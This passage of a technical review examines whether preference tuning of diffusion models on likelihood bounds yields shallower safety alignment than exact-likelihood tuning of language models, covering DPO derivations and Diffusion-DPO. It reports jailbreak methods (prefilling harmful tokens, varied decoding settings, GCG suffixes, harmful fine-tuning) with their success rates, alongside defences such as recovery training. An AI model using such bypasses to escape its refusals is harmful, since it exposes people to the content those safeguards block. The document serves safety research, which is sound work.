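# Does preference tuning without exact likelihoods yield shallower alignment?

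## What preference tuning needs from a likelihood, and what makes alignment shallow

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a generative AI model learns from comparisons between outputs. Human raters, or another AI model, mark the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Training then makes the better output more probable and the worse one less probable. Chatbot developers use preference tuning to make answers more helpful and teach models to refuse harmful requests. Image generator developers use it to bring pictures closer to what people like.

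Preference tuning depends on the likelihood of an output, which is the probability that the model assigns to it. Autoregressive language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so developers can compute their likelihoods exactly. Diffusion models produce an image or a text by removing noise or masks over many steps. Calculating their exact likelihoods takes too much computation, so developers tune them using a bound on the likelihood or a noisy estimate of it. This raises the question of whether alignment trained on these substitutes is shallower, and therefore easier to bypass or undo.

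### From comparisons to a training objective

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. Most methods turn such pairs into a training signal by assuming the Bradley–Terry model, in which every output has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and a rater prefers the winner with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The function $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a reward difference of 2 in the winner's favor gives about 88%.

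In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older approach, developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs and then tune the generative model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The model $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$ and assigns likelihood $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to output $y$ given prompt $x$. The collection of prompts is $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the tuned model's own outputs, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence relative to the reward.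 Without this penalty, the model could drift to outputs on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution of the objective above,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

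where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible output. Solving for the reward, however, gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and since the last term is the same for winner and loser, it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(s_\theta)\big],\qquad s_\theta=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

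The preference score $s_\theta$ combines four log-likelihoods, those of the winner and the loser under both the tuned model and the reference model. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and tuning has raised the winner's log-likelihood from −20 to −18 and lowered the loser's from −21 to −24. The score is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss on this pair has dropped from 0.69 to 0.47. The pair's weight in the next update, $\sigma(-s_\theta)$, has dropped from 0.50 to 0.38, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

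Reinforcement learning also needs likelihoods. Its policy-gradient methods adjust a model according to the reward of sampled outputs, using each sample's likelihood before and after an update. In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write the same KL-regularised objective for image generators and identify the missing likelihood as the obstacle to borrowing these methods from language models.

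### Why autoregressive models have exact likelihoods

By the chain rule of probability, the likelihood of a text $y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

An autoregressive model computes exactly these factors, and at each position its probabilities over the vocabulary already add up to one. For example, if the model gives "I" a probability of 0.5, "cannot" 0.4 after "I", and "help" 0.25 after "I cannot", the likelihood of the three-token answer "I cannot help" is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. Its natural logarithm is −3.00, the sum of −0.69, −0.92 and −1.39. The calculation is exact, and a single pass through the network scores every position of a finished text.

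An exact likelihood does not constrain where in the text tuning makes its changes. Suppose tuning raises the first two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.5 and leaves the third alone. The likelihood doubles to 0.10. It would also double if tuning raised only the third, from 0.25 to 0.5. The DPO loss depends only on the likelihood of the whole text, so both changes affect it equally. Alignment can therefore be limited to the opening words even when likelihoods are exact, and any argument that inexact likelihoods cause shallowness has to show an effect beyond what exact ones already permit.

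### Why diffusion models do not

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process of corruption. For images, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, a fixed forward process adds a little Gaussian noise at each step until only noise is left, and a network learns to undo the steps one by one, typically about a thousand of them. Write $y_0$ for the finished image and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the increasingly noisy versions of it. The probability of one complete denoising path is easy to compute, because it is a product of single steps. But many different paths can end in the same image, and its likelihood is the total over all of them:

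$$\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)=\int \pi_\theta(y_0,y_1,\dots,y_T\mid x)\,dy_1\cdots dy_T.$$

Each $y_t$ is a whole image, so no computer can evaluate this integral directly. *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) identifies this as the core difficulty in adapting DPO to image generators. One can instead track the density along a differential equation that deterministically turns noise into images. Lai and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for training, and add that gradients taken through the entire sampling process can vanish or explode. In this literature, "intractable" means that a calculation takes too much computation at the scale of training, not that it is impossible.

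Text diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream use masks in place of noise. The model starts from a row of masked positions and fills them in over several steps. A path here is the order in which it fills them. If the model fills one position at a time, the three-token answer has six possible orders, and a 100-token text has 100!, a number with 158 digits.

### The likelihood bound and its two defects

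What developers can compute is a quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), or likelihood bound for short. Let $z$ stand for a path and $q(z\mid y)$ for the known corruption process that leads from the finished output back to noise or masks. Then

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y,z\mid x)}{q(z\mid y)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y,z\mid x)}{q(z\mid y)}\right]=B_\theta(y\mid x).$$

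The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). In practice, one draws a random timestep, corrupts the finished output to the level set by that timestep, measures how well the model restores it, and averages over several draws.

Suppose that a text diffusion model generates the three words of "I cannot help" in a random order, and that the answer has a probability of 0.08 under three of the six possible orders and 0.02 under the other three. The exact likelihood is the average, 0.05, and its logarithm is −3.00. The likelihood bound is the average of the two logarithms, −2.53 and −3.91, which is −3.22. The difference of 0.22 is the bound gap. A developer who draws only one order gets either −2.53 or −3.91 at random, and the estimator variance measures this spread. Averaging over more draws reduces the variance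 but not the bound gap, because the average approaches −3.22 rather than −3.00.

In general, the bound gap equals $\mathrm{KL}(q(z\mid y)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(z\mid y,x))$, the mismatch between the paths the corruption process produces and the paths the model would have taken to the output. The gap closes only if the model changes. In the example, it would be zero if all six orders gave the same probability. Estimator variance, however, can be reduced with more computation. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a text diffusion model it falls in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ draws. Each draw requires another pass through the network, so training runs use few. The noise also biases the DPO loss, because $\log\sigma$ is nonlinear.

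How much harm the bound gap does to preference tuning is less obvious than it looks, because the preference score consists of differences. If $g_\theta(y)$ and $g_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ are the bound gaps of the tuned and the reference model on output $y$, then replacing all four log-likelihoods by their bounds shifts the score by

$$-\beta\Big[\big(g_\theta(y_w)-g_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\big)-\big(g_\theta(y_l)-g_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

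The gap distorts the score only if tuning changes it by different amounts for the winner and the loser, since a constant gap cancels, however large. Zhu and colleagues treat this distortion as minor, arguing that the gap is negligible for a well-trained model with very small time steps. That is reasonable at the start of tuning but less certain later, because tuning deliberately worsens the model's fit to the losers, and the gap may not stay small for outputs the model fits badly.

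Some methods replace the likelihood bound with a trajectory-based estimate, which adds up the log-probabilities of the denoising steps the model took to generate a sample. This requires a stochastic sampler and a record of the whole path, whereas the bound needs only the finished output.

### Three senses of "shallow"

The term comes from research on autoregressive models. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety alignment shallow if it changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. They offer this as a common explanation for two kinds of weakness, one that appears when people use the model and one that appears when people train it further. The word therefore covers three properties, each with its own measurement:

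- **Confined change.** Tuning alters only an early part of the output or of the denoising process. Researchers measure this by comparing the tuned model with its untuned counterpart position by position, usually with a KL divergence at each token. For an image model the comparison would run over denoising steps, the early ones of which fix the overall layout.
- **Easy bypass.** The safeguard fails when somebody disturbs the model at use, for instance by supplying the first words of a compliant answer or by changing the sampling settings. The measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully under a given attack.
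- **Easy loss.** The safeguard disappears in further training. This may be an attack with harmful examples or benign fine-tuning, meaning training on harmless data by someone with no wish to weaken safety. Here the measure is the rise in harmful answers after a given amount of training.

A plausible mechanism connects the three in autoregressive models. In ordinary language, an answer that begins "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal, and even an untuned model has learnt this pattern. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) bases a formal definition of shallow alignment on this tendency, since training can make the first few tokens a refusal and rely on consistency to produce the rest. If an attacker replaces those tokens, little stops the model from complying.

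But these properties do not always occur together. *ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately keeps the safety intervention at a few early positions, but puts an explicit assessment of the request there instead of a stock refusal, which is meant to make the confined change hard to bypass. In text diffusion models, even "early" is ambiguous, because the model may fill the last position of an answer in its first step. A confined change in refusals also does not establish how deep safety goes in general. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, accepts that researchers have traced some refusals to localised components, but denies that this makes safety as a whole an appended filter.

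General quality benchmarks measure none of the three. Zhu and colleagues evaluate their tuned model on mathematics, code and instruction following, and Choi and colleagues evaluate theirs on how well images match prompts and other reward scores. These tests show whether preference tuning worked as optimisation, but a model could improve on all of them while its refusals still depended only on the first word of the response.

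### What else differs between the models

Comparing attack success rates on an autoregressive model and a diffusion model would not isolate the effect of the likelihood, because the models differ in at least three other ways.

*A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that autoregressive models use causal attention, in which each position draws only on earlier ones, while most text diffusion models use bidirectional attention. A user of a text diffusion model can therefore fix words in the middle or at the end of an answer as well as at its start. This architectural difference gives attackers an opening unrelated to likelihood estimation.

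Training data differ too, even among text diffusion models. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model, and was trained on another 580 billion tokens, so it may have inherited some of its behaviour from a model with exact likelihoods. Safety training also varies in amount and content between developers, and image generators learn from different material altogether.

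Decoding turns a model's probabilities into an output. Autoregressive models fix one token at a time, in order. Text diffusion models can fill several positions at once, usually those with the highest confidence, and some samplers mask finished tokens again and replace them. This might remove a harmful opening, but it might equally remove a refusal. Many text diffusion models also generate in blocks from left to right, which makes them partly autoregressive in practice.

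A clean test would hold all of this fixed and change only the likelihood estimate. Choi and colleagues come close by varying the estimator, the loss and the sampler separately within a single image generator, but they measure rewards and training efficiency, not robustness.

The cases begin with autoregressive language models, which have exact likelihoods and serve as the comparison group. In the next four cases, researchers trained image or text diffusion models on bounds or estimates of the likelihood. Each case was chosen to show a different property of the substitute. Two further cases, one on text and one on images, were chosen because they directly test whether safety training survives attack or further training.

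## Language models with exact likelihoods: refusals confined to the first words

Developers tune autoregressive chat models on exact likelihoods, but the safety training is often still shallow. Qi and colleagues showed this in two families of open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Each family has a base model, trained only to continue text, and an aligned model, which its developer tuned further to act as a safe assistant. The researchers gave these models the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a benchmark covering 11 kinds of misuse, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers complied.

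### A refusal needs only its opening

Llama-2-7B-Chat, the aligned Llama model, began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The aligned Gemma model began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable". To measure how much safety these phrases alone provide, the researchers started the base models' answers with them and let the models continue. Without an opening, the Llama-2 base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. The rate fell to 14.4% after "I apologize", 8.1% after "I am unable", and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". That last opening cut the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

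Even with an exact likelihood, tuning can therefore make a model look safe by changing only the first few words of its answers. If tuning cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.005, the likelihood of the whole answer falls a hundredfold, even if the probabilities of the later tokens don't change. The DPO loss improves substantially, but if someone supplies that first token, the model continues the answer as it would have before tuning.

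### Measuring the change token by token

To find out whether aligned models really use this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each one with its base model at every position of a harmful answer. The measurement has four steps:

1. Take a harmful request $x$ and a complete harmful answer $y$. The researchers had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo write an answer to each HEx-PHI request.
2. For position $k$, give both models the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of that answer.
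3. Record the probability that each model assigns to every possible next token $v$, and compute the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

4. Average $D_k$ over all the answers and plot it against $k$.

Suppose only two tokens are possible at the first position, "Sure" and "I". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and the aligned model gives them 0.02 and 0.98. The divergence is 1.09. If at position 20 of a harmful answer the base model splits its probability 0.60 to 0.40 and the aligned model 0.55 to 0.45, the divergence is only 0.005, and the two models would continue the answer in almost the same way.

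For both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in the newer Llama-3.1-8B, from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

The divergence between aligned and base models reflects differences in style and formatting as well as safety. Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned one, and most were punctuation, line breaks and other structural elements rather than harmful words. High divergence late in an answer is therefore weak evidence of deep safety unless attacks at that point also fail.

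### How the shortcut fails

In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the start of a compliant answer. Qi and colleagues found that prefilling five harmful tokens made Llama-2-7B-Chat answer harmfully 42.1% of the time, and prefilling 40 raised the rate to 57.0%. Attackers can also sample repeatedly without prefilling, varying the decoding settings until an answer does not begin with a refusal. This succeeded for 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests.

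Newer models had the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested several on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. A prefill of 25 tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens.

Further training removes the shortcut just as easily. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens, where the model's probabilities also changed most.

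If safety depends on those tokens, protecting them during fine-tuning should preserve it. The researchers tested this with a loss that held the first five tokens close to the aligned model's probabilities and constrained later tokens much less. Fine-tuning on the same 100 harmful examples with this loss gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% with the ordinary loss. Benign fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised the rate to 23.4% with the ordinary loss and 3.2% with the constrained one, with almost no difference in summary quality. This kind of damage also occurs in image diffusion models, but it varies between models, and the aligned Gemma model lost hardly any safety on the summaries even with the ordinary loss. The alignment remains shallow under the constrained loss, which makes the safeguard harder to lose in training but no harder to bypass with a prefill.

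### Why training settles for the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the shortcut to what models encounter during training. People who write example answers refuse harmful requests at once, and would not naturally begin with harmful instructions and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers. Once it consistently opens with a refusal, it almost never begins a harmful answer, so training almost never penalises it for continuing one.

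This explanation fits reinforcement learning better than DPO. The rejected response in a DPO safety pair is usually a complete harmful answer, and the loss includes the probability of each of its tokens given the harmful tokens before it, so DPO does train on harmful beginnings. But it lowers the probability of one recorded continuation, which is different from teaching the model to stop and refuse.

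The preference data may also favour early changes. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues report that the differences between preferred and rejected answers are often concentrated in the early tokens. They cut off the answers in preference data at various points, then trained reward models and DPO models on the shortened versions. If the opening is enough to tell the preferred answer from the other, a model can learn the preference without attending much to the rest, whether its likelihoods are exact or approximate.

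### Training models to recover

The remedy that follows is to show the model the beginnings of harmful answers and train it to abandon them. Qi and colleagues built 256 recovery examples, each consisting of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half the training draws, the model learnt to refuse immediately. In the other half, it first saw between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then learnt to refuse. The resulting text breaks off mid-instruction, and this incoherence is why such examples are rare in ordinary training data. To keep the model useful, the researchers also trained it on its own earlier answers to harmless requests.

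This extra training raised the per-token KL divergence on the later tokens of harmful answers, and the attacks became much less successful:

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG), HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied decoding settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

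GCG searches for a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes the model likely to begin with a compliant phrase. The weaker result against GCG suggests that a deeper refusal does not help equally against every attack. Recovery training reduced general quality only slightly, with the model's win rate against a fixed competitor falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training also reduced the safety lost in benign fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning could still make the model unsafe.

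Zhang and colleagues tested how far into a harmful response recovery training still works, using prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, a Gemma-2-9B model with recovery training refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with at most 1.3% without it. Recovery training moved the point of failure deeper but did not remove it. These figures may slightly understate safety because the researchers counted only refusals that included a typical refusal phrase within the next 50 tokens.

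Their own method, Any-Depth Alignment, doesn't change the model's weights. Chat models receive a short marker where their turn begins, and the researchers suspected that safety training had tied refusal to this marker. At regular intervals during an answer, for instance every 100 tokens, their system copies the conversation so far, inserts the marker again and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the original answer. With this procedure, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 harmful tokens.

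A second version skips the extra text and applies a simple linear classifier to the model's internal activations at the inserted marker. It kept refusal rates near 100% at every depth tested in all the open models. It also worked on a distilled DeepSeek model that seldom refused when prompted by the marker alone. These models evidently still represent the harmfulness of a text well after they stop acting on it. Their alignment is shallow in how they choose the next token, and changing the decoding procedure can compensate for much of this. Attack success rates therefore reflect the decoding procedure as well as the training.

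### Reasoning before refusing

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* that aligned models base refusals on surface signs of harm, without working out why a request is harmful, and so miss harmful requests in disguise. They trained classifiers on the activations of individual attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They then disabled the 10% of heads in the first 11 layers that were most informative for reasoning questions. Classifiers for those questions dropped to about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, while classifiers that separated safe from unsafe answers stayed near 100%.

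A classifier can detect information that the model does not use, so this result alone does not show what refusals depend on. Hu and colleagues report that safety and reasoning benchmarks led to the same conclusion.

Their remedy has two stages. They first fine-tune a model to write out its reasoning before answering. For Llama-2-7B, ordinary safety examples left an average attack success rate of 26.0% across several kinds of disguised request, and safety examples with reasoning brought it down to 7.6%. The remaining failures included answers with sound reasoning and a harmful conclusion, or the reverse. In the second stage, the researchers therefore compute one DPO loss for the reasoning and another for the final answer:

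$$\mathcal{L}=w_{\mathrm{reason}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{\mathrm{reason}}+w_{\mathrm{answer}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{\mathrm{answer}}.$$

Another language model scores how much the winner and loser differ in harmfulness in each part, and the weights depend on these differences. If they differ by 1 point in the reasoning and 3 points in the answer, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Exact likelihoods make it simple to separate the parts, because the log-likelihood is a sum over tokens and can be split anywhere. Hu and colleagues report better resistance to disguised requests than with ordinary DPO, but they did not measure how the change is distributed over token positions.

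*ShallowDefend* measures per-token divergence from the unaligned model for a model that assesses the request before replying. The divergence lasted through the whole assessment and declined only after the model had made its decision. When the researchers overwrote that decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match.

### Does sequential training force changes to the front?

Several researchers argue that shallowness is built into autoregressive training itself. Their argument starts from a basic property of the log-likelihood. Before a model turns its scores into probabilities, each possible token has a raw score $z$, called a logit. The effect of raising the correct token's logit is

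$$\frac{\partial \log p(y_t)}{\partial z_{y_t}}=1-p(y_t).$$

A token with probability 0.05 therefore gives a training signal of 0.95, while one with probability 0.99 gives only 0.01. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it well, so the later tokens add little training signal and most of the learning happens in the first words.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* develops this into a theorem that covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The theorem assumes that, after some position, the base model gives every next token of the recorded answers a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions is then smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ bounds how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. If $\epsilon$ is tiny, gradient descent barely changes the model's predictions at those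 positions.

Real models satisfy this assumption only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next recorded token rose sharply after the opening, but the researchers report values of around 0.5, which they consider high for open-ended text. At 0.5, the signal from a token is about half its maximum, which is weaker than at the opening but still far from zero, and an answer has many more late tokens than early ones. The theorem also requires a smaller learning rate the more steps training takes, which limits how far the parameters can move in total, so it does not cover longer or more forceful training runs.

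Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a stronger conclusion by a different route. Let $h_t$ be the harm expected from an answer after its first $t$ tokens, averaged over the ways the model might continue. Young proves that the gradient of expected harm is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}]=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

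A position contributes only if the token chosen there affects the expected harm. If the first five tokens determine whether an answer will be harmful, $h_t$ no longer depends on the sixth or later tokens, and the covariance at those positions is exactly zero. Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them.

The theorem is narrower than that conclusion. It averages over answers that the model samples itself, as in reinforcement learning, so it makes Qi and colleagues' explanation precise. DPO on recorded pairs does not meet this condition, because the rejected harmful answers still contain openings that the model would no longer sample.

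Young's proposed remedy resembles training on recovery examples. It adds a penalty whenever the model, placed partway through a harmful answer, fails to start a refusal. Once the answer's harmfulness is determined, an undiscounted penalty of strength $\mu$ raises the log-odds of a refusal by $\mu$. If the base model had a 1% chance of starting a refusal at a given position, a penalty of 5 would raise that chance to 60%.

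Bach and colleagues also hold that later tokens receive weaker gradients, and they apply this to supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO. Yet they reduced the problem in autoregressive models by training them to suppress the tokens that the base model still favoured in harmful contexts. The success rate of prefill attacks fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

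### What a change of schedule did to depth

A more direct test of the gradient argument would keep the DPO loss and vary only how training proceeds. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) comes close to this. Kumar and colleagues started with versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which others had removed the built-in refusals, so the models had to learn safety from the preference pairs. They filtered two public datasets for pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 pairs.

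To rank the pairs by difficulty, the researchers let the untuned model answer each prompt and checked whether its answer was closer in meaning to the winner or the loser. Pairs where it was closer to the winner counted as easy. Their method, Staged-Competence, trains in three stages of increasing difficulty and admits harder pairs gradually within each stage. After each stage, the tuned model becomes the new reference model. The researchers compared it with ordinary DPO and with three simpler schedules. This table gives the success rates of a 20-token prefill attack:

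| Method | Order of pairs | Reference model | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | none | none | 88.2% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | random | fixed | 41.6% | 60.0% | 34.2% |
| Sequential | easy to hard | fixed | 36.3% | 59.3% | 26.8% |
| Sqrt-Competence | harder pairs admitted gradually | fixed | 35.4% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| Curri-DPO | three stages, random within each | updated | 36.9% | 43.0% | 24.9% |
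| Staged-Competence | three stages, harder pairs admitted gradually | updated | 29.1% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

To measure depth, Kumar and colleagues took 200 unsafe answers and calculated how far tuning had lowered the log-probability of each token. The total reduction over an answer was about three times as large with Staged-Competence as with ordinary DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction per token was 3.3 with ordinary DPO, which makes a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 with Staged-Competence, which makes it about 8,000 times less likely.

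Even the lower figure counts against the claim that standard objectives leave late positions untouched, since ordinary DPO had changed them considerably. One reason may be that the signal from a token in the rejected response grows with $1-p$, so it strengthens as training lowers the token's probability $p$. The theorem for DPO excludes this effect by limiting how far the parameters move.

A weaker form of the gradient argument may still hold, in which early tokens receive more than their share of the learning even when late tokens receive enough to matter. Staged-Competence increased late suppression by a factor of 2.7 and total suppression by a factor of about 3, so it strengthened the change at nearly every position without clearly shifting it towards the end.

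Suppressing a particular harmful text also differs from refusing. Ordinary DPO suppressed the harmful text at later positions, but a 20-token prefill still succeeded against it in 34% to 60% of cases. The model may have learnt to avoid the recorded wording while still complying in other words.

Sorting the pairs from easy to hard hardly helped Qwen3-8B by itself, so their order was not solely responsible for the improvement either. Updating the reference model also matters, because it resets every preference score to zero and lets the next stage push the model further from its starting point. Kumar and colleagues measured token-level suppression only for ordinary DPO and the full method, so their data do not show how much ordering and reference updates each contributed to the depth of alignment.

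On Qwen3-8B, changing the training schedule while keeping the same architecture, preference data and exact likelihood shifted the success rate of a prefill attack by 36.5 percentage points. A gap of that size between an autoregressive model and a diffusion model would therefore not be enough to show that the likelihood estimate caused it.

Models with exact likelihoods can therefore be aligned either shallowly or much more deeply. None of these experiments tested whether inexact likelihoods make alignment shallower, because none replaced the exact log-likelihood with a bound or a noisy estimate. The gradient argument does not settle the question either, because it depends on late tokens being easy to predict from earlier ones. A text diffusion model that learns to fill masks in random order must sometimes predict the end of a refusal without seeing its beginning, so its training signal does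 not necessarily concentrate on the first words.

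## Image models tuned on preference pairs through a likelihood bound

Wallace and colleagues (2024) adapted DPO to image generators in a method called Diffusion-DPO. Because each image's likelihood is intractable, they used bounds and approximations to arrive at a comparison of how well two models remove noise from two pictures.

### From an image's likelihood to four denoising errors

The derivation first moves the reward and the KL penalty from the finished image $y_0$ to the whole path $y_{0:T}$, which runs from pure noise $y_T$ to the image. Sun, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, state this objective for a whole family of penalties. With the KL divergence it reads

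$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y_{0:T})\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y_{0:T}\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{0:T}\mid x)\big).$$

Two models can reach the same picture by different paths, so the divergence between their paths is at least as large as the divergence between their finished pictures. The new penalty is therefore an upper bound on the original one. In return, the comparison between the two models splits into single denoising steps:

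$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{0:T}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{0:T}\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{t-1}\mid y_t,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{t-1}\mid y_t,x)}.$$

Both models start from the same Gaussian noise, so the probability of the starting point cancels.

However, preference data contain only finished images, and the formula also requires the noisy versions the tuned model would have passed through to generate them. Sampling these is intractable, so Diffusion-DPO adds noise to the finished image and treats the result as the model's own path. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Inversion-DPO*, attribute large estimation errors to this substitution. It introduces no error only if the two kinds of path have the same distribution, which is also the condition *DiPOD* (2026) gives for a bound gap of zero. After the substitution, a likelihood bound replaces each of the four log-likelihoods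 in the preference score. A difference between lower bounds is not itself a bound, so the new score can be higher or lower than the exact one.

Evaluating every timestep for every pair would still take too long, so Diffusion-DPO uses Jensen's inequality to move the average over timesteps outside the logarithm. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, the loss at the average score is never larger than the average of the losses at the individual scores. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) describes the result as an upper bound on the loss for the whole path. If two timesteps give scores of 4 and −2, the loss at their average, 1, is 0.31, while the average of their separate losses is 1.07. Training on the average of the separate losses needs only one random timestep per pair.

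The last change uses the fact that each denoising step is Gaussian. To make $y_t$, training mixes the image with random noise $\epsilon$, and the network tries to predict that noise. Its squared error on the winner is $e_\theta^w=\|\epsilon^w-\epsilon_\theta(y_t^w,t,x)\|^2$, and the other three errors have the same form. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-k\big[(e_\theta^w-e_{\mathrm{ref}}^w)-(e_\theta^l-e_{\mathrm{ref}}^l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

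The scale factor $k$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for each timestep. *Linear-DPO* (2026) keeps this weight as a function the developer chooses in advance. *Aligning Protein Conformation Ensemble Generation with Physical Feedback* (2025), which applies a similar loss to protein shapes, drops the weight and tunes the remaining scale as a single setting.

| Change in the derivation | Bound or approximation |
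|---|---|
| Whole path in place of the finished image | Bound: the penalty can only grow |
| Noising process in place of the model's own reverse path | Approximation, with an error in either direction |
| Average over timesteps moved outside the logarithm | Bound: the loss can only grow |
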